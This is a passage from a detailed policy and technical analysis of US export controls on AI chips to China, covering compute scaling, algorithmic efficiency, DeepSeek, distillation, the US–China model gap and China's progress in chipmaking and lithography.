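The rule also left out Khan's proposals for reports on chip buyers and identity checks on large cloud customers. These would have been the easiest measures for safety researchers to use, because they would have produced information about who could train large models, while a presumption of refusal produces very little. Anderljung had feared that policymakers would overuse the bottleneck, and policy on AI chip sales did move in that direction.

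The government also acted without its allies. Khan had wanted either all the producing countries to adopt a control or none of them. A week before the rule came out, Chhabra agreed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a public discussion of technology policy, that it made no sense to restrict a technology if a firm in another country took over the sales. He also considered chipmaking machines a good target because they take so long to copy. When the talks with the Dutch and the Japanese dragged on, the administration went ahead. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, described this as "a down payment" to show allies that the United States was willing to lose sales first.

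### The reasons officials gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the rule, justifies the controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its supercomputers to track its own citizens. According to the rule itself, China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, jam and intercept signals, and plan logistics.

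Throughout these documents, AI appears as something that makes armies and police more effective. The stated reasons do not include the accidents, loss of control and careless races that had worried Dafoe. Buchanan insists that the official justification was true and sufficient, and that the controls would have been sensible policy even for someone who did not expect very powerful AI. He may be right, but a rule written only to slow down nuclear simulations would have had less need for a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on how fast chips exchange data, since the government already had a limit on whole supercomputers. The form of the chip control fits Buchanan's own conviction about scaling better than it fits the list of weapons.

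### The first months

American companies had to stop some of their work in China at once. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported ten days after the rule that much of the attention was on the clause about American citizens and green card holders. The White House received many calls from alarmed allies and companies. To limit the disruption, the bureau let foreign companies keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023, provided the chips were for customers outside China. It expected the rule to bring in about 1,700 more license applications a year, nearly all of them for chips.

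The three largest American makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, complained that the rule hurt them while foreign rivals could keep selling. They lobbied Congress and the agencies heavily, and one person familiar with their talks with the administration thought they had persuaded officials to let them keep a great deal of their Chinese business. Nvidia, which got 21 percent of its revenue from China in 2022, redesigned its chips and fought the limits in general. A former Commerce official thought this general opposition was a mistake, because the company might otherwise have had more influence over where the limits were set.

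Allied governments had the reverse complaint, that Washington was asking them to give up sales it had already given up itself. One American official admitted in October that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join. Dutch and Japanese officials had been reluctant, but the talks sped up after the rule was published. Sullivan met officials from both countries in Washington in January 2023, and by the end of the month the two governments had agreed to restrict their own companies. That fits the CSET researchers' expectation that American restraint would bring the others along. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, gave a less flattering explanation, saying that Japan could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with the United States.

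The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies and protect its own technological dominance. In December, China brought a complaint against the United States at the World Trade Organization. Allen and Goldston report that Chinese officials also threatened countries that were considering joining the US controls. China did not impose comparable controls in those first months, though it later restricted exports of several minerals that chipmakers need.

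### How much did the strategists cause?

Chinese companies would very probably have faced tighter chip controls even without the strategists. The Commerce Department put a Chinese military university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers were used for nuclear weapons work, and it added more Chinese supercomputer builders in 2019. The Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Dutch to block sales of EUV lithography machines to China. Career specialists worked on the problem too. Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*, a profile of the official who handled export controls at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, credits him with helping to form policy on AI and chipmaking equipment under Trump and Biden.

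The answer differs for each part of the rule. The list of 28 organizations and the limit on supercomputers continued a seven-year-old policy, so the strategists probably made little difference there. Some controls on machines for advanced fabs were likely anyway, given the SMIC listing, but CSET supplied detailed knowledge of which machines mattered and what each possible limit would cost, which its former staff then used. The countrywide limit on AI chips is the hardest part to explain without the strategists. No earlier measure had done anything like it, it ended what Allen and Goldston call nearly 30 years of trade policy, and it hit one of America's most successful companies. It also came seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about large language models, so public excitement about AI can't have been the cause.

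Most of this evidence comes from the participants, who have reason to remember their part as decisive, and from journalists who interviewed them. But the dates and job moves are documented, and they fit the participants' account. The strategists probably brought the chip controls forward by at least a year or two and shaped them around AI training. Without the strategists, the release of ChatGPT would probably have led some administration to the same idea later, after Chinese companies had bought far more H100s.

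Open Philanthropy's money also mattered, mostly because of the people it helped bring together. By August 2021 its grants to CSET came to about $102 million. But the foundation did not pay for this policy, and its reasons for the first grant were in tension with the result. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make the risks from advanced AI much worse. It hoped that CSET would give them better advice. Three years later, former CSET researchers helped bring in controls whose announced purpose was the largest possible technological lead.

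## Did AI capability go on depending on large training runs?

The officials who limited chip sales to China in October 2022 expected more compute to keep producing more capable AI. They had little evidence for this besides the scaling-law papers and GPT-3. Since then, developers have used hundreds of times more compute for training, and several have found ways to train more capable models with less of it.

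### Scale and spending

Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its successor, Grok 4, followed that summer and took about 5 × 10²⁶, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

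In July 2026, Grok 4 still had the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Had the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Companies had stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate training compute, which certainly explains part of the gap, though growth may also have paused. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which it labels speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

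The cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these produce the fivefold annual growth in compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Most of this money does not pay for the final training runs of new models. Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

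Growth in training compute will probably slow. Companies have been making training runs 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because longer ones would not be worth the wait. If nothing else changed, a fivefold annual growth rate would fall to about 3.6-fold. Chip production also limits growth, since the total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can outgrow the industry for now because they held only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If their share began at a quarter and their compute grew fourfold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world within about three years. Brockman told Congress in 2018 that compute was becoming less of a bottleneck, but in 2026 it was what the leading companies were shortest of,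 which would help a government that wanted to withhold it.

### The same ability for less

The efficiency gains that Hernandez and Brown measured in 2020 have continued, and in some fields they have been faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the compute needed to classify images with 93 percent accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Training such a classifier cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If compute requirements kept halving every nine months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about a fortieth as many four years later.

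Language models are harder to measure, because developers keep changing the training text as well as the method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author (Patel and Han, 2026) tried to separate the two effects. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on many combinations of them. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 13 months.

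Those models used at most 10¹⁹ operations each, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's total, and Patel and Han doubt that careful selection of text helps large models as much. They also think that compute savings are the wrong way to value the better recipes. Very large training runs tend to fail because numerical values grow too large or memory runs out, and much of the research went into preventing these failures so that developers could use more chips at all. Other improvements help much only at large scale. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a method saves 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small developer gains little from a method like that and could not have discovered it.

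Pilz and colleagues worked out what efficiency gains do to competition between rich and poor developers. In their model, a developer's investment i buys some number of operations, and those operations produce some level of performance p:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ describes how many operations a dollar buys, and fₐ how much performance those operations yield. As both improve, a given level of performance requires a smaller investment every year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance every year, including for the developer who invests the most. They call this the performance effect. If all developers have the same algorithms, the poorer ones keep reaching capabilities that the richest one already had, while the richest one keeps moving ahead.

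If the rates above hold, with the leader's compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving 1.9-fold, the leader's effective compute grows about 9.5-fold a year. A developer with the same algorithms and a tenth of the leader's compute would then be roughly one year behind, and one with a hundredth roughly two years behind.

Followers catch up completely where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits. Dangerous abilities may work in a similar way, because once a model can help someone make a pathogen, another company's having a better model does little to reduce the danger. Leaders can also widen the gap by keeping their algorithms secret, or close it at once by publishing their models. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the largest investors would deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use the interval before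 an ability spreads to prepare defenses against it.

### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3. In January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3 and works through problems step by step. Many people took the models as proof that chips no longer mattered, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 states that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 rule. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. A later paper in *Nature* put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000.

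The V3 report gives the cost of one successful run, explicitly excluding earlier research and experiments, and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That estimate relied on unnamed sources and could be far off, but DeepSeek would have needed more than the 2,048 chips it used for the final run to carry out the experiments too.

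V3 was efficient, though less of a break with the past than the headlines suggested. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3, and a sixth of what Sastry and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, which was 21 months older and less capable. A sixfold reduction in 21 months means the computation needed halved about every eight months, near the rate already known from image recognition. American companies had become more efficient too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations. V3 used between a third and a twelfth of that. By the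 rough calculation above, V3 should have been 6 to 13 months behind that version of Claude, but it overtook it after six months.

DeepSeek itself still thought chips mattered. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. In the December 2025 technical report on its later V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute than the leading American models had, and promised a larger run. A company in DeepSeek's position might exaggerate its handicap, but in 2024 it would have had more to gain by telling investors and customers that it could do without the chips.

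### Longer thinking

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were a bigger change. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers first pretrain these models to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to good answers.

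Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. Epoch AI cannot say how much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning and how much from letting models compute for longer, because both happened within a few months. One of the four measures it examined showed no speed-up. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for.

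Pretraining contributed little to the early gains. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, meaning they predicted text about equally well, but scored 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table lists 129 and 147. Either gap is more than a year of progress at the new rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on where the extra inference happens. If it happens mostly when customers use the model, the best performance is expensive with every use. Anyone who steals or downloads a model gets less out of it without a large stock of chips, and the first systems to match skilled people may cost too much to run in large numbers. Rules that apply above a training compute threshold would also stop tracking what a model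 can do. If the inference happens mostly inside the company, to produce training material for the next model, the effects are harder to predict. The possibilities range from a revival of pretraining to a loop in which each model improves its successor.

Reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning run on the same AI chips as pretraining, so refusing to sell those chips to a rival hurts it at least as much as before, and now limits how many copies of a model it can use and how long each can reason. But a regulator who watches only for the largest training runs sees less of AI development than before. Copies of a model can attempt problems separately without constantly exchanging results, so a developer can spread this work over many sites. Counting operations also measures inference less well than it measures pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents,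 programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the arithmetic speed of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

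Sources disagree over how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American one suggests that the chip controls would be working if the Chinese were not copying, and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers. DeepSeek acknowledged in its *Nature* paper that the web pages in V3's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a developer may distill to some extent unintentionally.

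If Washington is right, the first premise of the case for compute survives in an awkward form, because the distilled model still owes its abilities to a large training run, but one that somebody else paid for, in another country, on chips the copier was never allowed to buy. Chip controls can't prevent this kind of copying. The owner of the stronger model can, by checking who its customers are and what they ask for, but only by serving honest customers less well. Distillation on its own also leaves the copier behind whoever it copies.

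### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

The fullest recent evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He tested them all on the same collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The loss, which he calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for the latest models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

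The evaluation group METR fitted lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead, because each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a smaller amount. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast of transformative AI, now works at METR.

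The 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, gives a rough idea of how much of this could come from compute. Nine months at the new rate takes the loss from about 0.90 to about 0.78. For compute alone to do that, it would have to grow by a factor of:

(0.78 / 0.90)^(−1/0.05) ≈ 17

Compute usually grows fivefold a year, or about 3.3-fold in nine months. The remaining factor of five would have to come from better algorithms and data. Counted in doublings, compute would then account for roughly two-fifths of the improvement.

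That share could easily be too low. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used chips it already had. OpenAI's curve fits the first part of this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If OpenAI made up two years of missed growth at once, that would be a 25-fold increase in compute, enough to explain the whole drop. The data can't show whether this happened, because OpenAI did not publish the compute used for each model. The fit also has other weaknesses. The exponent comes from web text and the small models of 2020, OpenAI changed the way it splits text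 into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

The share of AI progress that comes from compute matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down by acting on compute alone. If compute supplied two-fifths of the progress, freezing it would leave more than half the pace. In practice, a freeze would slow progress further if it covered all of a developer's chips, because researchers need chips for the experiments that find better algorithms. A cap on the size of a single training run would not restrict those experiments. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, found with the help of AI, could come as soon as 2027. This would lower the share of progress that comes from larger runs, though the AI systems doing the research would need chips too.

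OpenAI's Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss rather than on compute, and not go past each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. A METR staff member quoted in the same blog post thought loss was a much better measure than compute because a very large part of the recent acceleration seemed to come from compute efficiency. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in reply. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) pointed out that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much loss misses. Among models with published weights (the trained parameters), those with equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the best ones,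 with a range from 35 to 75 percent.

If closed models behave the same way, even a perfectly enforced limit on loss would therefore slow progress by perhaps half. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported the idea anyway in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warned that companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, and could jump ahead when the limit ended. Writers on superintelligence used to worry that idle chips would allow the same kind of jump.

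### Seven months

If compute is what separates leaders from followers, American companies should have stayed ahead of Chinese ones, and they have. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a shortest gap of four months and a longest of 14, according to Epoch AI. The scores of models released up to early August 2026 show how long Chinese developers took to match each American one:

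| American model | Released | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 7½ months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 7 months |
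| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5½ months |

The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, equivalent to about two months of progress, so the apparent narrowing in the last row may be noise. Kimi K3 still scored five points below Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time.

The gap looks smaller when measured against open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI calculated that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. For finding and exploiting security holes in software, the gap was six to seven months in October, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These figures probably understate the gap, because developers can train for well-known tests and those who are behind have more reason to. They also exclude models that American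 companies have built but not released, such as the internal model at the end of OpenAI's loss curve.

By the rough calculation above, a developer with the leader's algorithms and about a quarter of its compute should lag by seven months. A Chinese company with the same lag and much less compute than that must be making up the difference some other way, whether through better engineering or distillation.

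### Three claims, six years on

The strategists of 2020 tended to run together three claims about compute, and the record since then treats them very differently.

The claim that nobody can build the most capable AI of the day without a great deal of compute has held up. No developer with a small stock of chips has produced a frontier model, and DeepSeek, which came closest to seeming like an exception, complained of a chip shortage. This evidence does not fully isolate the effect of compute, because the companies with the most chips also have the most money and many of the best researchers. In 2020 a strategist could have stated the claim in terms of the largest training run, but that wording no longer fits. Developers now use much of their compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and the largest known run, Grok 4's, did not produce the best model. Grok 4 was not markedly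 better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms.

Grok 4 also counts against the claim that anyone with enough compute can build the most capable AI using known methods, and Meta is a clearer counterexample. Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The model scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, four points below an updated V3 that DeepSeek had released the month before. OpenAI had more compute than almost anyone and still made hardly any progress in pretraining for nearly three years. The claim was wrong, so whether a model exceeds a legal limit on operations is weak evidence of what it can do.

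The claim that an ability still takes a lot of compute after someone first reaches it was also wrong, and by a wider margin than the efficiency measurements of 2020 suggested. Microsoft's Phi-4, released 21 months after GPT-4, outscored it on Epoch AI's index, 131 to 126. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, about a twenty-fourth of the estimate for GPT-4. Some of its training text came from OpenAI's models, so distillation accounts for part of the reduction in compute. Microsoft published the weights, and Phi-4 runs on a single gaming graphics card.

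## Did advanced chipmaking stay in a few countries?

The CSET researchers expected China to keep depending on foreign companies for its best chips if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines. By late 2026, a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan still did nearly all of the most advanced work. China had got further with old machines than many American officials expected, but it still produced little computing power.

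### The suppliers in 2026

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging have become much more important to AI chips since 2021. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor and keeps it supplied with data. Advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory through thousands of tiny wires on a shared slice of silicon. A country that makes good processors but lacks either technology can't make a competitive AI chip.

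| Step | Main suppliers in 2026 | Concentration since 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced processors | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Higher |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei in China | Somewhat lower |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Little changed |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Little changed |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML, with about 1 percent for Nikon | Little changed |
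| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | Unchanged |

TSMC took a little over half of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2020 and about 70 percent in 2025. It dominates AI chip manufacturing even more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging the leading AI chip designers use, and all the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers and packaging in its estimates come from TSMC. The main change in geography is that TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

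Chip design has spread a little. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (one equals the computing power of one H100), while Google's TPUs, which it develops with the American company Broadcom, came to 2 million in the third quarter alone. That is twice the second-quarter figure and about a third of Nvidia's quarterly average. Buyers therefore have more designers to choose from, but nearly all of those designers are American and depend on TSMC.

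Chipmaking has spread much more at older nodes. China now has about 30 percent of the world market for older chips used in cars, appliances and factory equipment, according to a Rhodium Group estimate reported by DW.

### How old machines print fine lines

In October 2022 the United States tried to keep Chinese fabs from making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, but SMIC had already made more advanced chips. That July, the analysis firm TechInsights had found 7 nm SMIC circuits in a bitcoin-mining chip. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor, which alarmed Washington. SMIC had no EUV machines, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to older ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

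A single exposure can't print lines closer together than a limit that depends on the light and the lens:

half the distance from one line to the next ≥ 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine has a numerical aperture of 1.35 and uses 193 nm light, so the limit is about 36 nm, and the lines it prints in one exposure can repeat every 72 nm at best. The tightest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm. (Node names stopped matching any real dimension on the chip long ago.) An EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and usually has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so in theory one exposure can print lines about every 20 nm, which is fine enough for those wires.

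Fabs get around the limit with multipatterning, which makes the pattern for one layer in several rounds. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps, which leaves lines 40 nm apart. Another version doubles the lines after a single exposure. The fab prints temporary ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges, leaving two walls where each ridge stood. Doing this twice turns every ridge into four lines, close enough together for the wiring of a 5 nm chip.

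Each round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and often another pass through the lithography machine, so a fab with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The patterns also have to line up to within a few nanometers, and an error in any round can ruin the chip. If a chip had a 99.5 percent chance of surviving each round, 82 percent of chips would still work after 40 rounds and 67 percent after 80.

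Larger chips have lower yields, meaning a smaller share of them work, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. If its process left an average of one defect in every five square centimeters, a 665-square-millimeter piece of silicon would have a 26 percent chance of having no defects, and a 400-square-millimeter piece would have a 45 percent chance. Those are roughly the sizes of the processor dies in Huawei's main AI chips of 2025 and 2026, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to the smaller size to improve yield, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the larger dies and the new chip depends much more on SMIC.

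*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the process was still in the 7 nm class and the chip was much less efficient than foreign ones. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 percent denser. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, but apparently without a viable yield, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project.

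Khan and Flynn predicted in 2020 that without EUV, Chinese fabs would not get past 7 nm for the foreseeable future. They were wrong about what the machines can do, because multipatterning can go further. But for six years the prediction has roughly held for what a Chinese fab could make in quantity at a reasonable cost.

Their bolder prediction was that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced fabs if the three governments blocked sales of the machines. This remains untested because the governments kept allowing many sales. Between 2021 and 2024, China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, a category that includes immersion machines.

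### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's strongest chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

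Multipatterning is only part of the reason. Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026, and estimated how many chips Huawei could build with each kind of memory it could get:

| Ascend model | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory used instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in | 430,000 |
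| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one chip in six would therefore use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of each chip to become the bigger problem by 2028.

SMIC's capacity matters too, though people disagree about how much. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. If SMIC made nothing else, that would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year. Making 1.5 million Ascends takes only about 3 million dies, but SMIC also makes other products. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls this capacity a more immediate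 constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Huawei could have enough silicon while its smaller Chinese competitors have too little.

Huawei makes up for some of its weakness by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them, while an Nvidia rack joins 72. The gap is also smaller per dollar. At rough prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move equal amounts of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, where a chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters to write its answer. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its customers get closer to the chips' full speed.

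In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In 2030, Huawei plans to start stacking layers of transistors in its AI chips, which would fit more transistors on each chip without finer lines. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028, starting from a much more advanced process.

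### A Chinese ASML

In 2023, Chinese companies supplied about 3 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, up from about 2 percent in CSET's studies, and about 10 percent of the equipment bought by fabs in China, or 15 percent by another estimate (CSIS). Their shares have probably grown since then. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers until the United States restricted sales to it in 2022. It is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

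Lithography has been China's weak point. Its 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The Chinese lithography firm SMEE had a 90 nm prototype by 2011 but has sold hardly any 90 nm machines.

The first Chinese immersion machines arrived in 2026. They were made by Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company that had taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a newer firm linked to Huawei. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines for testing. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, mentions a plan to make about 20 in 2027. Reuters' unnamed source thought the machine was still far from matching ASML's, and JP Morgan analysts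 cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that run reliably for thousands of wafers.

Forecasts of when China will catch up depend on what counts as catching up. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion systems in high volume in two to five years, according to TrendForce. The AI Futures Project set a harder target, Chinese immersion machines in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, and used ASML's history as a guide. It judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly level with ASML's machines of 2007. From that point, ASML took eight years to sell a machine that could make 7 nm chips, and its customer TSMC took 11 years to make them commercially. At the same pace, China would reach the first milestone in 2033 and the second in 2036.

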